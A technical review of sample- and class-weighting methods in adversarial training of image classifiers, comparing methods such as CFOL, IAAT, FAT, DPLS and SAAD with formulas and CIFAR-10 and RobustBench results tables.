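Adversarial training makes a network much more robust on some classes than on others. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, although the dataset has equal numbers of both. Class-level methods try to reduce this difference by giving more weight to the classes with the highest adversarial losses.

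Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, compared worst-case weights for individual images with those for classes. Their method, CFOL, draws half the training images evenly from all classes and the other half mostly from classes with high losses. Drawing a class more often has the same effect, on average, as giving it a larger weight, and the extra computation is negligible.

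Under PGD-20, AT's accuracy on its worst class was 23.5%. Weighting individual images raised this to 23.7%, and weighting classes raised it to 32.0%. Class weights also lowered average robust accuracy from 51.4% to 50.1% and slightly raised clean accuracy. They probably helped the worst class more because a class's average loss is much less noisy than a single image's loss. A mislabelled image can have a very high loss, but it hardly changes the average over the 5,000 images in its class.

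Zhi and colleagues derived class weights from a worst-case problem like DONE's, but with a different measure of distance from equal weights. The resulting weight relative to an equal share is

$$1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

where R_k is the average adversarial loss of class k, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses across classes. With η = 0.25, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets twice the usual weight. The weight rises in a straight line with the loss instead of exponentially, so it stays moderate.

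CODAT was tested against several other methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. One of these, from *WAT* (2023), adds class weights to TRADES and bases them on each class's loss on a validation set.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.81% | 47.01% | 18.80% |
| TRADES | 82.38% | 49.52% | 24.50% |
| CFOL | 81.37% | 43.01% | 22.10% |
| WAT | 80.05% | 46.80% | 30.90% |
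| CODAT | 80.62% | 46.57% | 32.30% |

CODAT raised worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points and lowered the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. CFOL did much worse here than in its designers' own AutoAttack test, where it raised worst-class accuracy from 12.6% to 20.7%. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image.

### Class weights or class-dependent labels?

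Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, train a student network to match a robust teacher's probabilities, and adjust how sharp those probabilities are for each class. They do this by dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 softens them. If the teacher's scores for two classes are 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 5.

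After each epoch, the method compares every class's loss R_k with the mean and updates the temperature τ_k. A version with class weights updates w_k in the same way but in the opposite direction:

$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta_\tau\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|},\qquad w_k\leftarrow w_k+\eta_w\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

The next table shows one update for four invented classes. Each class starts with a weight and temperature of 1, and the update uses the paper's initial step sizes of 0.1 for temperatures and 0.05 for weights.

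| Class | Adversarial loss | New temperature | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.8 | 0.900 | 1.050 |
| Deer | 1.4 | 0.957 | 1.021 |
| Ship | 0.7 | 1.057 | 0.971 |
| Car | 0.5 | 1.086 | 0.957 |

These changes add up over the epochs, but the method keeps every weight between 5/6 and 2.5, so a hard class never gets more than three times the weight of an easy one.

The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 show how weights and temperatures compare. All four versions build on the same teacher-based method, RSLAD.

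| Method | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, no adjustment | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| Class weights only | 50.69% | 25.40% |
| Class temperatures only | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| Class temperatures and weights | 49.96% | 31.80% |

Class weights alone didn't improve accuracy on the worst class, while temperatures raised it by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point. Temperatures hardly changed clean accuracy, which was 83.04% compared with 82.94% for RSLAD. But the weights in the second row come from an earlier method that measures difficulty by counting PGD steps, as GAIRAT does, while the temperatures are based on the loss, so the comparison may partly reflect a poor measure of difficulty. Adding loss-based weights to the temperatures raised worst-class accuracy by only another 0.8 points.

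Zhao and colleagues suggest that softer labels work better because they also limit overfitting. In every class, they measured a smaller gap between training and test loss with temperatures than with weights. Updating the temperatures takes very little computation, but the method needs a robust teacher, here a WideResNet-34-10, and 300 epochs of training.

### When some classes are rare

Class weights may help clean accuracy more when the training set has few pictures of some classes. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) regularly attack a subset of the training pictures and give more weight to classes with many errors. They also track which wrong classes the model predicts in those errors and push the decision boundary away from them. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, their full method raised AT's clean accuracy from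 56.33% to 71.80% and robust accuracy from 26.28% to 35.31%.

The weights are only one part of that method, which also corrects the loss for class frequency and changes the perturbation radius for each class. An older method that corrects only for class frequency reached 70.04% clean and 31.98% robust accuracy in the same comparison. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting for class frequency, not from measuring how hard each class is.

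## Weaker attacks, softer labels and teacher guidance in place of small weights

Giving a picture a small weight reduces how much the network learns from its label, as well as how much it learns to resist attacks on it. That may be why giving hard pictures less weight often lowers clean accuracy. Other methods keep the weights unchanged. Some use weaker attacks on hard pictures, so the network still trains on their labels at full weight. Others soften the labels, so the network isn't trained to predict them with full confidence.

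On CIFAR-10, weaker attacks raised clean accuracy by about two to four points and usually lowered robust accuracy by about one point. Softer labels raised robust accuracy by about two points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. They also gave higher clean and robust accuracy than weighting examples by the same difficulty score.

### A separate radius for each picture

In the instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) of Balaji and colleagues, every training picture has its own radius. Ideally, this radius would be as large as possible without taking in pictures of another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so IAAT stores a radius for each picture and updates it every epoch:

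1. It attacks the picture with the stored radius plus a small amount γ. If the network still answers correctly, this larger radius is the new candidate.
2. If the attack succeeds, it tries the stored radius and keeps that as the candidate if the network withstands the attack.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is the stored radius minus γ.
4. It moves the stored radius part of the way to the candidate:

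$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\epsilon_i+\beta\,\epsilon_i^{\text{candidate}}$$

Suppose γ is 2/255, β is 0.5 and two pictures start with a radius of 8/255. One is an ambiguous picture of a bird that the model misclassifies under both attacks, so its candidate radius is 6/255 and its new radius is 7/255. The other is a clear picture of a deer that the model still classifies correctly under an attack of radius 10/255, so its radius rises to 9/255. Over many epochs, the two radii can come to differ widely.

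The network then trains on the picture attacked within the new radius. If it misclassifies a picture even without an attack, it trains on the unmodified picture. MART does nearly the opposite and penalises instability most on misclassified pictures. IAAT uses the same radius for all pictures during a warm-up period, usually ten epochs, because almost every attack fools an untrained network and the radii would otherwise shrink rapidly.

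The table compares IAAT with standard AT at 8/255, using a 1,000-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, AT | Clean, IAAT | Robust, AT | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

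Clean accuracy rose by more than four points on CIFAR-10 and by about nine on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy fell by one to three points in three of the four cases and rose by 1.7 points in the fourth, the wide network on CIFAR-10. There is reason to doubt that gain, because the wide network's accuracy fell from 62.77% to 58.20% when Balaji and colleagues attacked each network with adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy. They didn't use AutoAttack, which came out the following year.

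A smaller radius for every picture would also raise clean accuracy. To compare IAAT with this approach, Balaji and colleagues trained ordinary networks with fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. Without IAAT's warm-up, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 89.62% clean accuracy but only 38.08% robust accuracy.

Whether IAAT is more or less robust than AT depends on the strength of the attack. Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with AT at a fixed radius of 16/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-50, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71%. Its accuracy was also higher under attacks of 8/255 (54.63% against 49.11%), but lower under attacks of 16/255 (22.72% against 35.82%).

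IAAT also takes more computation. As printed, the algorithm makes one or two trial attacks on each picture before the attack used for training.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) reduces computation instead. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced the method, which uses the same radius for every picture but stops PGD once the network misclassifies it. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes this attack as PGD-K-τ, where K is the usual number of steps and τ controls the early stop.

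FAT and GAIRAT respond in opposite ways when PGD fools the network early. If the attack first succeeds after three of ten steps, GAIRAT still runs all ten and gives the picture nearly the largest possible weight. FAT can stop at the third step, when no colour value has moved more than 6/255 from its starting point, and it leaves the picture's weight at 1.

Stopping the attack early also reduces the picture's pull on the network, which is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If the full attack would lower p to 0.14, but PGD stops just past the decision boundary, where p is 0.45, the pull is 0.55 instead of 0.86.

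The 2020 paper stops attacks early to avoid what it calls the cross-over mixture problem. A full attack can push pictures of one class deep into the region of another, and learning to separate the resulting mixture harms accuracy on new pictures. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training attacks grow stronger without a schedule.

Wang and colleagues included FAT in their CIFAR-10 tests of margin-based weights.

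| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10 | AT | 87.80% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | FAT | 89.70% | 48.79% | 47.48% |
| ResNet-18 | AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18 | FAT | 87.97% | 46.78% | 43.90% |

FAT gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy on the wide network and 3.1 on the smaller one, and lost about one point under AutoAttack on both. It had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. On the wide network, it also had higher accuracy than GAIRAT and MAIL-AT under AutoAttack.

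On the ResNet-18, FAT had 4.0 points more clean accuracy than TRADES but 4.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the TRADES penalty factor from 5 to 1, they gained clean accuracy and lost robust accuracy in about the same ratio. They measured robustness with PGD-20, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weaker TRADES penalty might achieve much the same as FAT. FAT's clearer advantage is that it saves many of the backward passes that PGD needs. It can also be combined with TRADES or MART.

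### Softer labels for harder pictures

Lee and colleagues found that removing hard pictures helps robustness only if the share removed suits the dataset and the radius. Their alternative, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every picture and makes the labels of harder ones less certain. Normally, the label tells the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. DPLS lowers this target to

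$$t_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,S_i$$

and divides the remaining 1 − tᵢ equally among the other C − 1 classes. Sᵢ is the picture's difficulty, based on how often the network misclassified the clean picture in the first 90 epochs. The program rescales the scores so that the easiest picture has S = 0 and the hardest has S = 1. The hardest picture's target is therefore λ, which is 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

An easy picture with S = 0.1 has a target of 0.95 for its correct class and about 0.006 for each of the other nine. For a hard picture with S = 0.9, the targets are 0.55 and 0.05, respectively.

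Softening a label has a different effect from shrinking a weight. With a soft label, the pull towards the correct class is t − p instead of 1 − p, where t is the label's probability for that class and p is the network's. The table compares the two methods as the network learns the hard picture, using a weight of 0.48 so that both start with the same pull.

| Probability of correct class | Full label, weight 1 | Full label, weight 0.48 | Soft label, target 0.55 |
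|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

The small weight only slows the network's move towards complete certainty, so the network can still memorise the picture if training lasts long enough. With the soft label, training raises the probability of the labelled class only up to 0.55 and lowers it if it goes higher. The network can still classify the picture correctly, since no other class has a target above 0.05.

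Lee and colleagues tested this difference by using the same difficulty scores as weights. They also tried giving every image the same amount of label smoothing, about the DPLS average. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³).

| Change to training | AT, clean | AT, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
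| Equal smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Weights based on difficulty | 86.10% | 53.20% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

With adversarial training (AT), the weights raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Smoothing all labels equally barely changed robustness, so the benefit comes from smoothing the labels of hard images more than those of easy ones.

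The TRADES results are less informative about soft labels alone. The TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so for DPLS-TRADES Lee and colleagues softened the labels in the clean loss and also weighted the penalty by difficulty. Its lead over weighting alone shows the effect of the softer labels in the clean loss.

Too much smoothing lowers clean accuracy. With AT, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 raised robust accuracy only to 54.29% and reduced clean accuracy to 86.09%. At 0.1, both were lower than at 0.5. Mild smoothing with λ = 0.9 gave 87.73% clean and 52.37% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than with plain AT.

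DPLS also raised AT's robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255, from 83.04% to 84.51%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing the hardest pictures had lowered both at that radius. On SVHN, the results show signs of gradient masking, because AT with DPLS had 76.53% accuracy under PGD but 42.01% under A³. Its accuracy under A³ is still 6.8 points higher than that of AT without DPLS.

Lee and colleagues also tried Liu and colleagues' rule, which weights each picture by the probability of its correct label, in standard AT. Clean accuracy fell to 25.91% and robust accuracy to 21.93%. The rule gives little weight to pictures the network hasn't learned yet, which may keep it from learning them.

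### Accuracy-crucial and robustness-crucial pictures

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, looked for the pictures that matter most to each kind of accuracy. They track a "robustness confidence" for every training picture, which is a running average of the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack:

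$$c_i^{t}=\alpha\,c_i^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{y_i}(\tilde x_i)$$

Here t is the epoch and α sets how slowly the average changes. With α = 0.9, an old value of 0.30 and a latest probability of 0.80 give a new value of 0.35. A single epoch with an unusually high probability therefore can't make a hard picture count as easy.

In the experiments, the 30% of pictures with the lowest confidence are called "accuracy-crucial" and the 30% with the highest are called "robustness-crucial". The names come from a comparison of seven training methods, which differed mainly in clean accuracy on the accuracy-crucial test pictures and in robustness on the robustness-crucial ones. With every method, networks had low robustness on the accuracy-crucial pictures and high clean accuracy on the robustness-crucial ones.

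Ge and colleagues then changed the two parts of the TRADES loss separately for each group, starting at the first cut in the learning rate:

- Raising the weight of the clean loss on accuracy-crucial pictures from 1 to 1.5 improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting and cost a lot of clean accuracy.
- Changing the clean loss on robustness-crucial pictures had little effect, probably because the network had already learned them.
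- Lowering the penalty factor gained more clean accuracy for each point of robustness lost when they did it on accuracy-crucial pictures.
- Raising the penalty factor gained more robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost when they did it on robustness-crucial pictures.

The resulting treatment leaves the clean loss alone and ranks all M training pictures by confidence. Each picture's penalty factor rises with its rank:

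$$\lambda_i=\lambda_{\min}+\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}\,(\mathrm{rank}_i-1)$$

In one tested setting, the factor ranges from 1 for the hardest picture to 15 for the safest, with 8 for a picture in the middle. TRADES normally uses 6 for every picture.

This is the reverse of ARoW, which gives safe pictures the smallest penalty, yet both papers report a better trade-off than TRADES. The two rules may be more similar than they seem. A safe picture's predictions hardly change under attack, so even a factor of 15 multiplies a small number. Pictures that are correctly classified but vulnerable probably fall near the middle of the ranking, where they still get a substantial penalty. The evidence for ARoW is stronger because Yang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, while Ge and colleagues tested their version of TRADES mainly with PGD-20.

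They did use AutoAttack for single-step training, which replaces PGD with one large step. The ranking sets the step size, so hard pictures get a weaker attack, much as in IAAT. FastAT and GradAlign are existing single-step methods.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, fixed step | Clean, ranked step | AutoAttack, fixed step | AutoAttack, ranked step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastAT | 76.13% | 89.22% | 38.94% | 37.27% |
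| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 75.96% | 76.50% | 38.41% | 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | FastAT | 48.47% | 61.29% | 16.93% | 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 48.65% | 49.78% | 17.03% | 17.38% |

The 13-point gain in clean accuracy for FastAT is partly due to a weak baseline. With a fixed step, FastAT's robustness collapses to zero during training, so Ge and colleagues had to use a network saved before the collapse. Ranked steps prevented the collapse, so the network could train for longer. GradAlign already prevents it, and ranked steps improved its clean and robust accuracy by much less.

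### Weights for learning from a robust teacher

A teacher network can supply soft labels that reflect what each picture looks like. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to match the probabilities of a larger robust teacher on attacked pictures. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. A ResNet-18 student trained with the distillation method RSLAD reached 52.21% accuracy under AutoAttack when its teacher scored 56.94%, but only 44.07% when its teacher scored 73.71%.

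They trace the problem to attacks that fool the student but hardly affect the teacher. A very robust teacher still gives the correct class a probability close to 1, so its soft label is nearly the same as an ordinary hard label and the student overfits. In one experiment, as they mixed more of the true label into a good teacher's soft labels, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more under attack and robust overfitting increased.

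Their method, SAAD, weights each picture by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities p on the student's adversarial example:

$$w_i=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. If the teacher assigns 99% to the correct class and splits the rest evenly among nine others, the weight is 0.08. If it assigns 60% to the correct class, 30% to another, and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other eight, the weight is 1.11, about 14 times as large.

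SAAD therefore favours pictures that the teacher finds ambiguous. This need not contradict the evidence against hard pictures, because the labels here are soft and the student doesn't have to memorise a single answer. The labels are also reliable, since the teachers' top choice was correct more than 94% of the time even on the most ambiguous pictures.

The weights have a cost in clean accuracy, however. When Lee and Chung added them to three other distillation methods, accuracy under the CW attack rose by seven to eight points and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points. To recover it, they added a second term, in which the student matches the teacher on the clean picture:

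$$\beta\Big(1-\frac{w_i}{\log C}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x_i)\,\|\,f_S(x_i)\big)$$

Here f_T and f_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and log C is the largest possible entropy. The term is strongest for the pictures with the least weight in the adversarial loss. With β = 0.2, its factor is 0.19 for the first picture above and 0.10 for the second. The next table shows the effect of β on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

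| β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| 0.1 | 85.49% | 50.14% |
| 0.2 | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| 0.25 | 87.93% | 47.02% |
| 0.3 | 88.13% | 42.65% |
| 0.5 | 88.19% | 40.78% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.2 increased clean accuracy by 2.7 points and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.6. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy by another 1.7 points but reduced robust accuracy by 7.1. Above 0.3, clean accuracy hardly rose. Because the best value is close to a steep drop in robust accuracy, β needs careful tuning for each new teacher and dataset.

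The paper's main comparison exaggerates the benefit of the weights. Under AutoAttack, SAAD with β = 0.2 is five points ahead of IGDM, the best earlier method. But SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later part of training, and the earlier methods didn't. When Lee and Chung gave IGDM the same averaging, it reached 86.09% clean and 48.18% robust accuracy, which reduced SAAD's lead to 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 1.5 points in robust accuracy.

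A suitable teacher helped more than the weights. With a teacher whose AutoAttack accuracy was 57.71%, IGDM reached 85.31% clean and 52.55% robust accuracy without weights, and SAAD's results were about the same. The weights are mainly useful when the available teacher is a poor match for the student.

### Which methods keep more clean accuracy than a small weight?

Only Lee and colleagues directly compared one of these alternatives with a small weight for hard pictures. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as percentage-point changes from each method's own baseline. For SAAD's clean-picture term, the baseline is SAAD without that term.

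| Method | Network | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights based on difficulty | WideResNet-28-10 | −1.1 | +1.4 | A³ |
| DPLS | WideResNet-28-10 | −0.1 | +2.2 | A³ |
| FAT | WideResNet-32-10 | +1.9 | −1.0 | AutoAttack |
| FAT | ResNet-18 | +3.1 | −1.0 | AutoAttack |
| IAAT | ResNet-18 | +4.1 | −1.2 | PGD-1000 |
| Clean-picture term in SAAD, β = 0.2 | ResNet-18 | +2.7 | −0.6 | AutoAttack |

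All the alternatives kept more clean accuracy than the weights did, but only DPLS did so without losing robustness. IAAT may lose more robustness than the table shows, because Balaji and colleagues tested it only with PGD.

Small weights don't always reduce clean accuracy. MeoW, which offsets its small adversarial weights with larger ones in a separate clean loss, improved it. FAT and IAAT keep the full loss on every label, and SAAD's extra term restores clean supervision where its weights are smallest. This suggests that clean accuracy suffers mainly when a small weight also stops the network from learning what the image shows.

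## How much of the accuracy gap reweighting closes

On CIFAR-10, the better weighting rules add about one to three points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and at most about two points of clean accuracy against a well-chosen baseline. A larger network or more training images adds considerably more to both. Reweighting also helps less when combined with other improvements.

### Two different gaps

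"Accuracy gap" can mean the difference between a network's clean and robust accuracy (the robustness gap) or the difference between its clean accuracy and that of a normally trained network (the clean gap). RobustBench lists a TRADES network with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, so its robustness gap is 31.8 points. A normally trained WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy, so the TRADES network's clean gap is 9.9 points.

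The clean gap depends on the choice of normally trained network. Bunzel uses 96.0% for the WideResNet-28-10, which would add 1.2 points to the gap. The gap also depends on the dataset. For exact architecture matches, Bunzel's average gap is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, although the perturbation radius on ImageNet is only 4/255.

A weighting rule changes only the adversarially trained network, so each point of clean accuracy it adds narrows the clean accuracy gap with the normally trained network by one point.

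### Each method against its own baseline

The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Each row compares two networks from the same paper, because baseline accuracy varies between papers by more than most methods improve it. For example, Wang and Liu measured a clean accuracy of 79.67% for TRADES on a ResNet-18, while Wang and colleagues (2021) measured 84.00%. The networks are WideResNets, except for DONE's ResNet-18. The GAIRAT and MART results come from Wang and colleagues (2021), and the rest come from the groups that proposed the methods.

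| Method | Baseline | Clean | AutoAttack | Change in clean | Change in AutoAttack | Change in robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | AT | 86.30% | 40.30% | −1.50 | −8.16 | +6.66 |
| MAIL-AT | AT | 84.83% | 47.10% | −2.97 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LRAT | AT | 83.02% | 46.13% | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| VIR-AT | AT | 87.13% | 51.94% | +0.96 | +0.04 | +0.92 |
| DONE, plain gradient steps | AT | 82.91% | 45.58% | +0.81 | +0.36 | +0.45 |
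| BiLAW | AT | 87.4% | 51.4% | +1.5 | +3.4 | −1.9 |
| MeoW-AT | AT | 87.03% | 53.92% | +0.96 | +1.41 | −0.45 |
| MART | TRADES | 84.76% | 51.40% | −1.60 | −2.00 | +0.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | TRADES | 84.00% | 53.90% | −2.36 | +0.50 | −2.86 |
| VIR-TRADES | TRADES | 84.95% | 54.55% | −0.25 | +1.46 | −1.71 |
| ARoW | TRADES | 87.65% | 55.15% | +1.79 | +0.84 | +0.95 |
| BiLAW-TRADES | TRADES, factor 6 | 87.1% | 53.6% | +4.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
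| MeoW-TRADES | TRADES | 85.07% | 55.60% | +0.70 | +2.60 | −1.90 |

MAIL-TRADES narrows the robustness gap the most, by 2.86 points (from 32.96 to 30.10). But only 0.50 points of that come from higher robust accuracy. The other 2.36 come from lower clean accuracy, which widens the clean gap by the same amount.

MeoW-TRADES narrows the robustness gap from 31.37 to 29.47 points and raises both clean and robust accuracy. Its clean-accuracy gap to the leaderboard's normally trained network falls from 10.4 to 9.7 points, a 7% reduction. ARoW closes about a fifth of its clean-accuracy gap, but its robustness gap grows by almost a point.

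BiLAW-TRADES has the largest gain in clean accuracy, but nearly all of it disappears when the baseline is TRADES with a factor of 5. With that baseline, the robustness gap narrows by 1.4 points instead of widening by 2.5.

### Why a narrower gap can be worse

A method can have a small robustness gap and still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has no gap on CIFAR-10, because its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. MAIL-AT and LRAT narrow the gap but lower both clean and robust accuracy, while ARoW and DONE widen it but raise both.

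On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's leading model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, a gap of 32.6 points. An older network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) has 60.38% clean and 28.86% robust accuracy. Its gap is about a point narrower, although its clean accuracy is about 15 points lower and its robust accuracy about 14 points lower.

Wang and Liu use two other scores, the plain average of clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r, and their harmonic mean:

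$$\mathrm{NRR}=\frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

MAIL-TRADES has a lower average of clean and robust accuracy than TRADES (69.0 versus 69.9) and a lower harmonic mean (65.7 versus 66.0). MeoW-TRADES raises its baseline's average from 68.7 to 70.3 and its harmonic mean from 65.1 to 67.2.

Each of these scores weights clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The average gives a point of each equal weight. In the harmonic mean, a robust point counts about two and a half times as much as a clean one when clean accuracy is 85% and robust accuracy is 54%. Bunzel argues against using any single score because it hides this weighting.

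The right exchange rate depends on how often the network will face attacks. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES only when q is above 2.36/2.86, or 83%. The threshold for VIR-TRADES is 15%. ARoW and MeoW-TRADES beat their baselines at any value of q. This calculation assumes an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, so the thresholds would differ for a weaker one.

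A method that raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, or the reverse, also needs to be compared with other methods at equal clean or equal robust accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did with ARoW and TRADES.

### Larger networks and more images

The next table shows the effect of changing the network's size or the amount of data instead of the sample weights. Each row again compares two results from one paper, in percentage points.

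| Change | Clean | Robust | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-32-10 | +2.4 | +5.3 | −2.9 |
| From PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, both with 1 million generated images | +5.0 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| From TRADES to robust self-training, with 500,000 extra images | +5.3 | +6.4 | −1.1 |
| Extra images, WideResNet-70-16 | +5.8 | +8.7 | −2.9 |
| 20 million generated images, on a slightly smaller WideResNet | +6.9 | +10.6 | −3.8 |

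The first row comes from Wang and colleagues (2021) and the third from Zhang and colleagues (2023). The other rows are pairs of RobustBench entries from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024).

In tests by Wang and colleagues (2021), using the larger network alone narrowed the TRADES robustness gap slightly more than MAIL's weights did on the wide network, and it also raised clean accuracy. Adding the 500,000 extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy by more than five points but narrowed the gap by only 1.1 points. MeoW's weights narrowed it by 1.9 points but raised the two accuracies much less.

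Larger models and more data also help more together than separately. With 1 million generated images, going from a WideResNet-70-16 to a deeper WideResNet-106-16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and left clean accuracy unchanged.

The quality of generated images seems to matter as much as their number. On a WideResNet-28-10, one RobustBench entry from 2021 used 100 million generated images and reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. An entry from 2023 used 20 million images from a better generator and reached 92.44% and 67.31%. The training methods may differ in other ways, so the better generator may not explain all of the improvement.

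In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's own training set. Its robust accuracy is 20.0 points below its clean accuracy, which is only 1.1 points below that of the leaderboard's normally trained network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the model first.

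The model that Bunzel listed as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, is this same network with an extra operation added after training. An attack adapted to that operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench accepts adapted attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, so the model now ranks second.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the scaling study behind the leading model. In that study, robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of data but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some attacks within the permitted radius change a picture enough to fool people too, so no training method should be expected to give those pictures their original labels.

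Using a larger network adds far more training time than weighting the examples does. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues (2023), a WideResNet-34-10 had four times as many parameters as a ResNet-18 and took almost twice as long per batch, while MeoW's weights added about 1% to the time. The gains from a larger network are also hard to pass on to a small one. Lee and Chung used the leading model as a teacher for a ResNet-18 and found that only 20% of the attacks on the student carried over to the teacher. The student then overfitted, losing 5.4 points of accuracy under PGD-20 between its best and last checkpoints. With a less robust teacher, 98% of the attacks carried over and the student lost only 0.15 points. Methods that add little computation, such as reweighting, are therefore still of interest for small networks.

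### What the weights add to a stronger baseline

Zhang and colleagues (2023) added MeoW to several baselines, which shows how much of its benefit remains when the baseline already has other improvements.

| Baseline | Clean, without MeoW | AutoAttack, without MeoW | Change in clean | Change in AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.37% | 53.00% | +0.70 | +2.60 |
| Robust self-training | 89.67% | 59.41% | +0.34 | +1.29 |
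| AWP | 85.22% | 56.03% | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The gain in robust accuracy halves when the baseline has extra images and falls by more than three quarters when it uses AWP. AWP without sample weights scored slightly higher than MeoW-TRADES on both measures. The two methods probably overlap because both reduce robust overfitting.

GAIRAT's RobustBench rank fits this pattern. The version that splits its weights between two attacks ranks 35th, with robust accuracy only 0.1 points higher than robust self-training without reweighting. MART, which also uses extra images and the same architecture, ranks 54th, with 87.50% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy.

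VIR-TRADES kept most of its gain in robust accuracy when trained with 20 million generated images, but it lost some clean accuracy. Sample weights can therefore still help when data is plentiful, though they help much less than the extra data does.
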